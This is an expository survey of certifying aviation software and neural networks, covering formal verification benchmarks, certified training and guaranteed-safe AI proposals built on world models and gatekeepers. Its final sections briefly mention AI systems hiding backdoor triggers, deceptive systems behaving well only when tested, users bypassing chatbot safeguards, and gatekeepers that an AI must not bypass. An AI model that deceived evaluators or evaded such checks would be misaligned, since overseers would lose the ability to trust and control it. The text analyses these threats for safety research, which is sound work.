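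If a model checker's result replaces a test, the manufacturer must first show the regulator that the tool is reliable for that purpose, a step called qualification. In a further study for NASA between 2014 and 2016, Rockwell Collins rehearsed this step for a model checker called Kind 2. Brahmi and colleagues explain that qualification can be a burden because it applies only to a tool with particular settings on a particular kind of machine. Engineers have to repeat it for each combination, which Airbus has automated, or keep obsolete computers running.

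### Software built without the process

DO-178C allows manufacturers to use software written without following the standard or for an earlier aircraft. They have to compare the existing evidence with what the new use requires and fill the gaps. If requirements or design documents are missing, engineers may reverse-engineer them from the code. Manufacturers can also ask for credit for service history, the software's record in operation. The record has to come from a comparable environment, with reliable problem reports and strict control over which version was running.

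Both options provide weaker evidence than the normal process. Requirements derived from code can copy its mistakes, as the team verifying PikeOS warned. Reviewers can still compare the new requirements with those for the whole aircraft system, but they lack one of the independent descriptions the standard relies on.

Service history alone can't establish that software meets the usual target for catastrophic failures of an airliner system, which is less than one per billion flight hours. If failures occur at exactly one per billion hours, the chance of seeing none in three billion hours is e<sup>−3</sup>, or about 5%. A fleet would therefore have to fly three billion hours without a failure to give 95% confidence that the target had been met. A thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would take a thousand years to do this, and any significant change to the software would weaken the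 earlier record. Service history can still support a claim about less critical software or add to other evidence.

An analysis like Astrée's is easier to add later than unit proof, because it needs no written requirements and leaves the code unchanged, but it provides only part of what DO-178C requires. Unit proof needs formal low-level requirements, which somebody would have to write for old software. Airbus planned to introduce its new process on new projects and then on two systems it was redesigning. Some teams with older software were only considering a switch.

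### Components that engineers train

DO-178C assumes that people decide what a program should do and then write code to do it, but a neural network gets its behaviour from training data. Its engineers can write requirements for the whole network, but they can't trace a requirement to particular weights, the numbers that determine what the network does. Measuring coverage doesn't help either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every neuron takes part in processing every input, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

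EASA's response is learning assurance, which extends the demand for evidence to the data and the training. Engineers define the conditions in which the network will operate. They show that the data represents those conditions, with correct labels and no important gaps, and keep separate sets for training and testing. They record how they produced each version of the network, from collecting the data to the final training run. They measure the network's performance on independent data and give a quantitative limit on how much worse it could perform on inputs it has not seen. Finally, they show that converting the network to run on the aircraft's computer has not changed its behaviour. The ordinary standards for software and hardware then apply.

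EASA set out these objectives in concept papers, the second of which appeared in March 2024. The papers focus on networks trained on labelled examples and not updated in flight. EASA will not initially accept machine learning in components at levels A or B, the two most critical. The papers do not yet fully cover reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards and is used for many of today's large AI models.

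The FAA has started with individual applications. It agreed with Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins, on how to certify a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computing power. Collins deliberately chose a level D function, since the pilot can ignore bad advice. The company had to provide test results and describe the training data, training process and operating conditions.

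A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has been writing a common standard, ARP6983/ED-324, that both regulators could adopt. The standard's process resembles EASA's. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first version will cover only levels C and D because the members could not agree on guidance for A and B. The draft was open for comment until mid-September 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). The committee, SAE G-34/EUROCAE WG-114 (2025), was then aiming to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE lists June 2027 as the target for the supporting information and for a study of what the standard would need in order to cover reinforcement learning.

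Learning assurance would be difficult to apply to a model that someone else has trained. Engineers can read ordinary software's code to find out what it does, but they cannot tell from a network's weights which situations were missing from its training data or whether the test data was independent. A manufacturer would need the original developer's records or would have to retrain the model.

The FAA's approach may leave more room for such models. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency is concerned that the draft standard focuses too much on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished network. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for properties such as the network's expected error and sensitivity to small changes in input, then show that the network on the aircraft meets them. But it also wants evidence that the data covers every valid input, so its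 approach still depends partly on work done before the network was finished.

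## Proving properties of neural networks after training, and training them for proof

The FAA wants evidence about the network that flies, so it matters what can be proved about a network once it is finished. Its weights are hard to interpret, but they define a mathematical function with simple parts. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A program can analyse the network's function directly, without the training data.

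A typical theorem states that for every input in a region *X*, the network's output stays in a set *Y*. For a collision-avoidance network, *X* might contain every situation in which another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, and *Y* every output except "clear of conflict". For an image classifier, nobody can write down the region that contains all pictures of cats, so researchers usually prove local robustness, which covers only small changes to one labelled picture. They let *X* be all pictures in which no colour value differs from the original by more than a small amount *ε*, and prove that the label stays the same.

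### Bounds and cases

A network with one input and two neurons, y = relu(x) + relu(−x), computes the absolute value of x. If x lies between −1 and 1, y is never more than 1. An engineer might want to prove that y is at most 1.5.

The method that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation, which calculates a range for each neuron from the ranges of its inputs, much as Astrée does for the variables of a C program. Here each relu returns a value between 0 and 1, so the calculated range for y is 0 to 2. The engineer's claim is true, but this range is too wide to prove it, because interval arithmetic doesn't account for the fact that the two neurons can never both be large.

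Splitting the region recovers this fact. If x is between 0 and 1, the second neuron returns zero and y = x. If x is between −1 and 0, the first returns zero and y = −x. In both cases y is at most 1, which proves the claim. Two cases are enough because both neurons switch at the same point, but *n* neurons that switch independently can require up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> cases, or about 10<sup>90</sup> for 300 neurons. The general problem for relu networks is NP-complete (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*), so every known method that always reaches an answer takes exponential time in the worst case.

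Modern verifiers avoid most of the cases by using linear bounds. When x is between −1 and 1, relu(x) is never above the line (x + 1)/2, and relu(−x) is never above (1 − x)/2. Adding the lines cancels x and gives y ≤ 1, which is exact and needs no splitting. In larger networks these bounds usually leave a gap too, so the verifier splits on a neuron, recalculates the bounds for each half and continues until it proves the claim, finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

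Interval bounds get looser as networks get deeper, because they treat each layer's inputs as unrelated. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured this when they replaced some linear bounds with intervals to spread the work over two graphics processors. The final bounds barely changed for a two-layer network but changed by as much as 792 for a six-layer one.

A designer could make the proof trivial by ensuring that no neuron can switch anywhere in the region. Every relu would then either pass on its input or return zero throughout, so the whole network would reduce to a straight line, y = ax + b, and the verifier could read off the maximum immediately. But the neurons that make the proof hard also let the network's output bend, and without them the network can't compute an absolute value. The best straight line on this region is the constant y = 1/2, which is wrong by 1/2 at both ends and in the middle.

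### Networks verified after training

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons, five inputs describing the aircraft's situation, and five outputs, one for each instruction. When researchers first checked ten properties of these networks in 2017, some proofs took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished.

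*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports how much faster verifiers have become. Three tools settled all 186 of the competition's combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds each. The property held in 139 cases. In the other 47, the tools found a specific input for which the network's output violates the property. Nobody had to write a proof step or an invariant, so this kind of post-hoc verification is far less laborious than the work on PikeOS.

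The table gives results from other parts of the competition for the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with splitting.

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same label throughout a box around a sentence and its paraphrases | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Local robustness, *ε* = 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
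| Traffic-sign classifiers with two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | Local robustness | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Local robustness | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label when some or all of the 150,528 input values change slightly | 18 | 0 | 0 |

In the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94%. This figure is a poor guide to how often a verifier would succeed on a randomly chosen network, because the people who proposed the questions selected them. For the vision transformers and the CIFAR-100 classifiers, they removed questions that a simple method could answer.

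The number of parameters is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is about 1,800 times as large as the bigger vision transformer, but the competition's winner settled every question about VGG-16. Its operations are simple, and changing a few pixels slightly can switch only some of its neurons. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are harder because their attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input. The competition's transformers had only two or three layers and labelled about 60% of pictures correctly, and their designers had replaced one standard component with one that is easier to analyse.

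No result in the competition is close to a proof about a frontier language model. In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues contrast the competition's networks with language models, which can have hundreds of billions of parameters. That is around a thousand times as many as VGG-16 has and more than a million times as many as the vision transformers have.

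The verifier is part of the trusted computing base. Eight of the 13 tools, including α,β-CROWN (once), returned at least one wrong result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The organisers can expose a false proof only if somebody finds a counterexample. The tool ACT reported proving all 200 properties of the vision transformers, 77 more than the winner. This may be a real advance, but ten of ACT's results elsewhere were faulty. A false proof about the transformers would probably have gone unnoticed, because the proposers had excluded the questions with easily found counterexamples.

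The competition does not yet require tools to output a proof that a separate checker, like Lean's kernel, could confirm. Ladner and colleagues describe this as a longer-term goal. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, although the network rounds its results when it runs.

Vibecheck, which finished second, had no faulty results and settled only 56 fewer questions than α,β-CROWN. Its developers built it in two months using the AI coding agent Claude Code. AI can therefore considerably shorten the work of building a verifier, but the tool still has to handle the same exponential number of cases.

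### Training a network for proof

An ordinary image classifier usually satisfies few local robustness properties, because tiny changes to a picture can change its answer. Certified training tries to make these properties both true and easy to prove.

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) explains the leading methods. Training normally adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. Interval-bound training uses the loss for a pessimistic case. For each training picture, it propagates intervals covering all pictures within *ε* of it through the network, then calculates the loss from the lowest margins those intervals allow between the correct label and the others. Reducing this loss pushes the network towards robust answers and narrow intervals.

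Interval loss alone tends to damage ordinary accuracy because intervals exaggerate the danger. A method called MTL-IBP therefore minimises a mixture,

*α* · *L*<sub>ver</sub> + (1 − *α*) · *L*<sub>adv</sub>,

where *L*<sub>ver</sub> is the interval loss and *L*<sub>adv</sub> is the loss on the worst picture that a quick search can find. The true worst-case loss lies between these two. A larger *α* usually gives more provable robustness and less ordinary accuracy.

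The table shows the accuracy of networks trained with MTL-IBP. Each entry gives ordinary accuracy and then certified accuracy, which is the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no change within *ε* alters the label. CIFAR-10 contains small pictures of ten kinds of object, and Tiny ImageNet has 200 kinds. The first column of results comes from a 2025 comparison by Mao and colleagues, which Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos cite.

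| Pictures and *ε* | Mao and colleagues (2025) | Kaulen and colleagues (2026) | Ladner and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 78.8% / 64.4% | 79.9% / 64.5% | 83.5% / 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.3% / 35.4% | 54.2% / 35.3% | 57.2% / 35.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 36.0% / 27.7% | 39.8% / 30.7% | 41.2% / 27.8% |

Ordinary training gives more than 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A developer who wants a guarantee against changes of 2/255 therefore accepts at least three times as many mistakes, and still gets no guarantee for about a third of the pictures. When the guarantee covers changes of 8/255, which are still small to the human eye, the network mislabels more than 40% of pictures. Simple interval training, a method from 2019, reaches the same 35% certified accuracy when well tuned, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger perturbations has stalled.

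Some of these figures are also too optimistic because researchers in this field commonly tune their methods on the same images they use for the final test. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images instead, every method did worse on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

The absolute-value example helps explain why the trade-off worsens as *ε* grows. A network can behave like one straight line around one picture and a different line around another, with its neurons switching in between. As the regions around the pictures expand, they leave less room between them for the bends that separate one label from another.

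Verification can take a lot of computing time even after such training. Ladner and colleagues describe an attempt to settle 60,000 robustness questions about six networks trained this way, with 1,000 seconds allowed for each question. About 5% remained unsettled overall, and 14% for one of the wider networks. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 and 1,585 hours on verification for two leading methods on CIFAR-10. A 100-second limit cut these totals to 208 and 227 hours and led to the same conclusions about which configurations were best. They recommend designing networks that can be verified quickly instead of spending ever more time on the last few images.

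A more direct approach is to penalise neurons that might switch. Suppose a neuron's input lies between *l* and *u* for all pictures within *ε*. The neuron can switch only if *l* is negative and *u* is positive, so the training program can add a penalty whenever their product is negative. Each neuron that becomes stable removes a possible split. If the penalty is too strong, however, the network loses nonlinearity it needs. Kaulen and colleagues found a similar effect with a related penalty that the leading methods use to keep intervals from growing too wide. With one method on Tiny ImageNet, weakening that penalty gave a better combination of ordinary and certified accuracy.

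How hard a proof is also depends on the way a network represents its function. ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same outputs but has more neurons that can switch, and Ladner and colleagues include some of the rewritten networks in their test questions. The best two verifiers settled all 120 questions in that set, but the tool that placed third overall settled only 78%. Conversely, the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that for any network there is another, as similar to it as one likes, whose robustness interval arithmetic can prove, so intervals are not too crude in principle. But the theorem guarantees only that such a network exists, and the one that training finds may be much less accurate.

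### Writing the weights directly

Developers can also skip training and set the weights directly. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write short programs that set every weight of a small network from a plain-language description. The tasks included checking card numbers, validating Sudoku grids and finding shortest paths. The researchers proved 12 of 15 networks exact on every input in a stated domain, using about a minute of processor time or less for each. One of the 12, which calculated days of the week, got every answer wrong until a constant the model had written as 4 was corrected to 5.

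The card-number network accepts any of 10<sup>16</sup> strings of digits, too many to test, but the digits affect its hidden neurons in such a regular way that the researchers had to consider only 145 combined states. They also proved that rounding can't change the answer, provided the hardware uses standard 32-bit arithmetic. The shortest-path network is exact up to a distance of 4,096 and reports 4,096 for any greater distance, without warning.

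These proofs establish much more than local robustness. They were possible because each task had a complete specification, whereas developers usually train a network when nobody can write down the rule. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program would be simpler for a stand-alone rule.

### A wrapper around an existing model

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing the model's weights. A wrapper makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the existing model on them and returns the most common label. If that label leads by a large margin, a slightly different input must produce the same label, because the distribution of its noisy copies overlaps heavily with that of the original input's copies.

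Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter worked out the exact distance in 2019. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the noise and *p* the probability that the model returns the winning label on a noisy copy. Moving the input a distance *d* can reduce this probability to no less than Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) − *d*/*σ*), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. The label still has a majority as long as this is more than a half, so the guarantee holds for every *d* less than

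*R* = *σ* Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*).

With *σ* = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, for example, *R* is about 0.58. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter achieved 49% certified accuracy at a distance of 0.5 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. A change of that size, spread evenly over a picture with 150,528 values between 0 and 1, would alter each value by a third of one brightness level out of 255. An attacker who concentrated the change on a few pixels could alter them much more.

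The method works with models of any size because it only has to run them, but it has several drawbacks. The wrapper can only estimate *p*, so the guarantee holds with high statistical confidence, not certainty. Even if 100,000 noisy copies of an input all produce the same label, the wrapper can certify a distance of only about 3.8*σ* at 99.9% confidence, and each certified answer takes 100,000 runs of the model. The model must also be accurate on noisy inputs, so developers usually have to train it further or put a noise-removing network in front of it.

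The theorem covers the wrapped system, not the original model, just as a proof about the gate in front of a division function doesn't cover calls that bypass the gate. It also guarantees only that the answer is stable, and a label that is wrong for the original picture will be equally stable.

### Proofs from understanding how a model works

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN work without any explanation of why a network gives its answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find one by reverse-engineering the algorithm the network learned in training. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) used such explanations to shorten proofs.

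The study used small transformers that read *K* numbers and return the largest. Each has a single attention layer, which lets the model combine information from different positions, and none of the other layers that language models contain. The explanation of how they work is that the model attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output.

Suppose there are 64 possible numbers and four positions. Running the model on all 64<sup>4</sup> sequences, about 16.8 million, proves its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works. A proof based on the explanation is shorter because it can check parts of the mechanism separately. For instance, checking whether the larger of two numbers always attracts more attention requires testing only 4,096 ordered pairs. But this proof guarantees a lower accuracy, because it has to assume that the worst result for each part could occur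 at the same time, even if no real sequence combines them.

Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding a network better leads to shorter proofs, and that for proofs of a given kind, more faithful explanations give stronger bounds. The strength of a bound can therefore be used to test the explanation behind it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general scheme as a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance.

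The main difficulty was what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors. A trained model follows the neat algorithm only approximately, and the differences look like noise. In practice, many of these errors cancel out. If 10,000 independent errors each have a typical size of *e*, their sum is usually around 100*e*, but a proof that can't use any pattern in them has to allow for 10,000*e*. With several layers, the allowances multiply until the guaranteed accuracy is worthless. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for arguments about typical cases, which would scale better but would no longer be proofs.

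Wu and colleagues (2024) later extended the method to small networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine permutations of five objects. Their proof ran about three times as fast as testing every pair of permutations, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The speedup is modest, and the task is small enough for a computer to check exhaustively. Exhaustive checking is impossible for language models, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>47</sup> prompts of just ten tokens.

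*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) handles larger models by proving much narrower statements. It studies the 124-million- and 355-million-parameter versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Earlier researchers had identified two attention heads, components that determine which tokens to combine, as detectors of repeated names. Zhang and colleagues took 60 sentences and considered small changes to the numbers that represent their tokens. They proved that one head kept its attention on the same token in all 60 sentences, but could prove this for the other head in only one. Inspecting the heads on the unchanged sentences had not revealed this difference.

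Those proofs concern the first layer. For deeper layers, the researchers estimated an error term by sampling and multiplied it by a safety factor of up to two. They found no counterexample in 450 tests, but a bound that depends on a sampled estimate is not a proof. For the 355-million-parameter model, the method certified 41% of cases, while a search for counterexamples found none in 91%. Each sample took about 45 minutes. The changes were also small. At settings of 0.001 to 0.002, they extend only 3% to 7% of the way to the nearest different token, so the region contains no other sentence that a user could type.

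### Scale and specification are separate obstacles

Some limits on network verification are computational. For a single layer with 262,144 neurons and 4,096 inputs, the weights alone take up 4 gigabytes, and a verifier needs additional memory for its bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin roughly halved the peak memory for one such network by dividing the calculation between two processors. When the verifier splits cases, however, most of the memory goes to adjustable values for each neuron, which their methods do not divide. More hardware would help with memory, but the number of cases would still grow exponentially and the bounds would still loosen with depth.

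If researchers solved all these problems, a developer would still have to specify what the verifier should prove. "For every prompt, the answer is honest" has the right form, with all prompts as *X* and honest answers as *Y*, but nobody can write *Y* in a language that a verifier can process. An honest answer matches what the speaker believes, so a formal definition would have to identify a model's beliefs in its weights and internal calculations, and researchers have no accepted way to do this. Proving that answers are truthful wouldn't require identifying beliefs, but it would require a formal description of the facts.

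Dolcetti and colleagues also find it harder to define properties for models that generate content than for those that assign labels. Among other things, they suggest requiring similar outputs for similar inputs. This property would be useful, but a model that gives the same false answer to every version of a question would satisfy it.

The sentence classifiers in the competition show how much a specification can leave out, even for a simple task. One of them recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. The researchers generated paraphrases of each question, used a language model to turn them into lists of 30 numbers, and found the smallest box that contained them all. A proof would show that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box, but it would not cover paraphrases outside the box, and it would assume that the language model represents the sentences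 sensibly. Across the two sentence classifiers in the competition, 61% of the statements to be proved were false, though some of the counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence.

Another way to avoid a formal definition is to check a network's output with a second network. The competition includes networks that generate pictures of a car at a requested distance. No formula describes what a car ten metres away looks like, so the property to prove is that a second network's estimate of the distance matches the request. Of 21 such properties, α,β-CROWN proved eight, refuted 12 and left one unresolved. A proof shows that the estimate matches the request, but this could be true even of a picture with no car in it. Developers could train a second network to classify answers as honest or dishonest and try to prove that it classifies every answer as honest, but its mistakes would then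 be part of the trusted computing base.

Useful proofs are possible for small networks when a specification exists. Some of the competition's networks predict how to run an electricity grid, and the properties limit how far their predictions can violate physical constraints such as the capacity of a power line. These networks have between 4,000 and 680,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN settled 68 of 69 questions about them, proving that the property held in 62. Faster verifiers would extend such results to larger grids, but they could not prove that a network is honest until somebody defines honesty precisely.

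### When the weights change

A proof about a network applies to one set of weights. Further training usually changes nearly all of them, if only slightly, so it affects nearly every bound in the proof. Dolcetti and colleagues say that verification only has to be done once unless the model changes, but language model developers update their models often.

If automatic tools can handle a network, its developer can simply run the tool again. This takes computing time but little labour, whereas seL4's engineers spent a person-year on reply capabilities. But the property may no longer be true. A network has no single faulty line that the developer can correct, as an engineer would in a kernel, so the developer usually has to train it again, which may break another property.

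Developers can also prove in advance that some updates are safe. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) applies interval arithmetic to the weights, giving each a range instead of a single value, and computes a bound on accuracy that holds for every combination of weights within those ranges. Suppose the absolute-value network computes y = *a* relu(x) + *b* relu(−x), where the output weights *a* and *b* can each be anything from 0.9 to 1.1. Splitting on the sign of x shows that y never exceeds 1.1, so the guarantee that y is at most 1.5 still holds after any update within these limits. Wider ranges would leave more room for learning but make the bounds looser, the same trade-off as with *ε* in certified training.

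Compact proofs may still work after an update if the model's mechanism stays the same. The checking program takes the weights as input, so researchers can run it on the new weights without rewriting it. If training has changed the mechanism, the program will return a weaker bound, and researchers will have to work out a new explanation. With randomized smoothing, the wrapper calculates a new guarantee for each input, so there is no stored proof to repair. But if the updated model is less consistent under noise, the guaranteed distance will shrink.

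## What guaranteed-safe AI proposals would have to prove

Nobody can yet prove from a language model's weights that the model is honest or harmless. Some AI safety researchers argue that such a proof is unnecessary if every action an AI system takes must first pass a check. Engineers could then prove that the check works and treat the model as a black box. This is partitioning, with the AI model in the place of the helicopter's untrusted camera software. But the check often has to predict what an action will do outside the computer. A check on software that runs a power grid needs a model of the grid, whereas the proofs about seL4 and SeKVM needed a model of a processor.

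### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named this family of ideas and gave it a common structure. It defines a guaranteed-safe AI system as one with a quantitative guarantee that depends on three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its environment. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces auditable evidence that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

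The world model should include every future effect that matters to the specification and be conservative where it can't be exact. It has to handle two kinds of uncertainty. Engineers may know how often a type of motor fails, so they can give failure a probability. But they may know only an upper limit on the wind speed on a particular afternoon, with no basis for saying which speeds below it are likely. Economists and engineers call this second kind Knightian uncertainty.

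The specification might be that the system never harms a human. That requires formal definitions of harm and causation, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither is easy to write, although theoretical proposals exist. They allow for several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them. They say the specification should reflect how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation, so writing it is partly a political task.

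The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system meets the specification for every input. A weaker one is a proved upper limit on the probability of a violation. An even weaker one is an estimate of that limit, which approaches the true value with more computation but may be badly wrong when engineers have to stop.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the world model, the specification and the verifier on separate scales. The world-model scale starts with no explicit model, then rises through simulators learned from data, models audited by human experts, and models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws. At the top, no particular model is necessary because the specification ensures safety in every possible world. Specifications range from none to a complete account of what people want in every situation, and verifiers range from no guarantee, through various kinds of testing, to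 full proof. A system can score high on one scale and low on another. For example, a complete proof about a simulator learned from data is only as reliable as the simulator.

Dalrymple and colleagues mainly argue for the approach on the grounds that tests can't rule out rare or hidden failures. Users got round ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, after months of evaluation. A developer can also hide a trigger in a network and make it cryptographically hard to find, and a deceptive system might recognise a test and behave well only during it. The paper compares AI with bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within a decade in the 1870s, before engineers had better theory. The comparison supports using mathematical models, but bridge engineers also rely on safety margins and inspections, and they don't prove that a bridge will stand.

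In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further and call proof the only path to controlled artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. They would require an AI system to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends, even if nobody understands the system. They would also build the surrounding infrastructure so that it provably cannot carry out forbidden actions. Their examples include DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area or after a set date. They expect AI to make producing such proofs routine.

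### Four possible subjects of a proof

Proposals for "guaranteed safe" AI would prove quite different things. The table matches each proposal to a way engineers have obtained guarantees for ordinary software.

| Subject of the proof | Route | What it requires | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's weights | Post-hoc verification, or co-design if developers train the network for proof | A formal description of good outputs and a verifier that can handle the network | Collision-avoidance networks |
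| A program extracted from the network | Replacement | A program that does the job about as well as the network | The AWS authorization engine |
| Each output or plan, submitted with a proof | Partitioning | A world model and a gatekeeper that the AI cannot bypass | The monitor for a drone's flight planner |
| The hardware and software around the model | Co-design for new equipment, partitioning or replacement for old | A description of what the model may access | seL4 and SeKVM |

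Advocates and critics largely agree that current methods are unlikely to verify the weights of large transformers. Omohundro, an advocate, gives this as the reason for concentrating on gatekeepers.

Extraction depends on mechanistic interpretability. Tegmark and Omohundro hope that researchers can recover the algorithm a network has learned, so that engineers can write it as ordinary code and prove the code correct. Even though the AWS team could specify their old engine's behaviour in Dafny, they still needed a year of comparison on real traffic. Nobody knows how long a specification of a language model's useful behaviour would be, or whether it could be much simpler than the weights. A program that captured only part of that behaviour would be safer to use but might be much less capable.

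Checking each output avoids this problem because the AI system can use any reasoning to produce it. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, so the AI searches for the proof and a small, trusted program checks it. A theorem about a gatekeeper would also hold for any AI model that submits plans to it, including new ones, just as SeKVM's theorem holds for any version of the untrusted services above its core.

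Proofs about the surrounding hardware and software are closest to what engineers have already achieved. They require no theory of biology or psychology to show that a model has no access to the internet, or that it cannot copy its own weights to another machine. But they cover only where the model's outputs go. If the model is allowed to answer a scientist's questions, a proof about the operating system won't establish whether an answer is dangerous.

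### A drone and a fence

Suppose an AI system flies a drone that must not cross a fence, and a gatekeeper checks every plan before the drone carries it out. The world model assumes that the drone starts to brake *t* = 0.2 seconds after a command and then slows by *a* = 5 metres per second every second. At speed *v*, it needs a stopping distance of

*d* = *vt* + *v*<sup>2</sup>/(2*a*).

At 10 metres per second, the drone covers 2 metres before it starts to brake and 10 metres while braking, so it needs 12 metres to stop. The gatekeeper therefore allows it to fly at this speed when it is 13 metres from the fence.

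To cover a whole flight, the gatekeeper needs an invariant, a condition that stays true throughout. Let *b* be the distance to the fence minus the stopping distance. If *b* is zero or more at take-off, and the gatekeeper permits only actions that keep it at zero or more, the drone can always stop in time. Control engineers call a quantity like *b* a barrier function. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme on these ideas, lists barrier functions among the certificates an AI system could submit for checking.

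If the real drone slows by only 4 metres per second every second, perhaps because of a tailwind, it needs 2 + 12.5 = 14.5 metres to stop. If the order to stop comes when it is 13 metres from the fence, it crosses the fence at about 3.5 metres per second and stops 1.5 metres beyond it. The proof is still valid, because it showed only that a drone with the assumed braking would stop in time.

Cautious engineers would use ranges instead of exact values. If braking is at least 3.5 m/s² and the delay is at most 0.3 seconds, the drone may need up to 17.3 metres to stop. A gatekeeper that enforced this distance would have prevented the crossing, but the drone would have to slow down sooner whenever it approached a fence. If the engineers allow for braking as weak as 1 m/s², the distance grows to 53 metres, and the drone may no longer be able to do its job.

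They could also have the drone monitor its own braking. If it brakes at 4 during an early stop in open space, the gatekeeper can increase the required distance for the rest of the flight. This won't help if the first hard stop is at the fence.

A capable AI pilot makes errors in the model more dangerous. If the quickest route runs towards the fence, a pilot searching for the fastest permitted plan will fly as close to it as the gatekeeper allows, where an error in the braking figure matters most. A pilot that flew at random would seldom get that close. The specification matters too, because it would allow a plan that hits someone on the drone's own side of the fence.

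### Whether anyone can model biology or society

The drone needs a model with two numbers, but Andrew Dickson, a critic of both proposals, argues that the AI threats people worry about most are far too complex to model. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, an engineer would need to predict its effects on a human body. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one especially simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a perfect theory, the engineer would need accurate data about the starting state of a particular body, which Dickson considers equally unattainable.

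Social effects are no easier to verify. When the gatekeeper checks a chatbot's answer, the developer can't know whether it will end up in a private email or a political speech. A true statement or a genuine photograph can also mislead people out of context, so it is unclear even how to specify misinformation.

Dickson adds that proofs about software don't address most physical risks. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of a Mars mission failing.

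Nora Ammann, who directs the British programme, has replied that a world model can be inexact as long as it is a sound over-approximation, meaning that it includes everything that could really happen, possibly along with things that could not. A model that gives only an upper bound of 50 on a temperature can be correct without predicting the temperature. The cautious version of the drone's braking works the same way.

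This answers the demand for perfect simulation, but a sound model can still be useless. For example, "any message might persuade any reader to do anything" is a sound over-approximation of human psychology, but a gatekeeper that relied on it would have to block every message. A useful model has to exclude enough possibilities for the gatekeeper to allow some actions, and nobody has shown how to build one for persuasion or for the effects of an unfamiliar virus.

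Omohundro's reply about DNA is more practical. A biosafety board would draw up a list of approved sequences, and the synthesiser would provably make nothing else. The machine would only have to compare the requested string of letters with those on the list, so engineers could specify and prove its behaviour with existing methods. They would still have to protect the list and the hardware against tampering.

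The board would make the biological judgements, so the proof would no longer be about biology. A list of forbidden sequences would be less restrictive, but it would let through any new pathogen nobody had thought to include. An approved list would stop that pathogen but would delay every new vaccine until the board had reviewed it. Much of the hoped-for benefit of AI in medicine lies in new molecules, so the board's reviews could become the main limit on progress.

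### Whether the problem has only moved

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing Python programs on random inputs, supports formal verification but thinks its advocates claim too much. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says of the safety problem that with the three-part framework "you've just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather have researchers spend that time on threat modelling, working out directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't happen.

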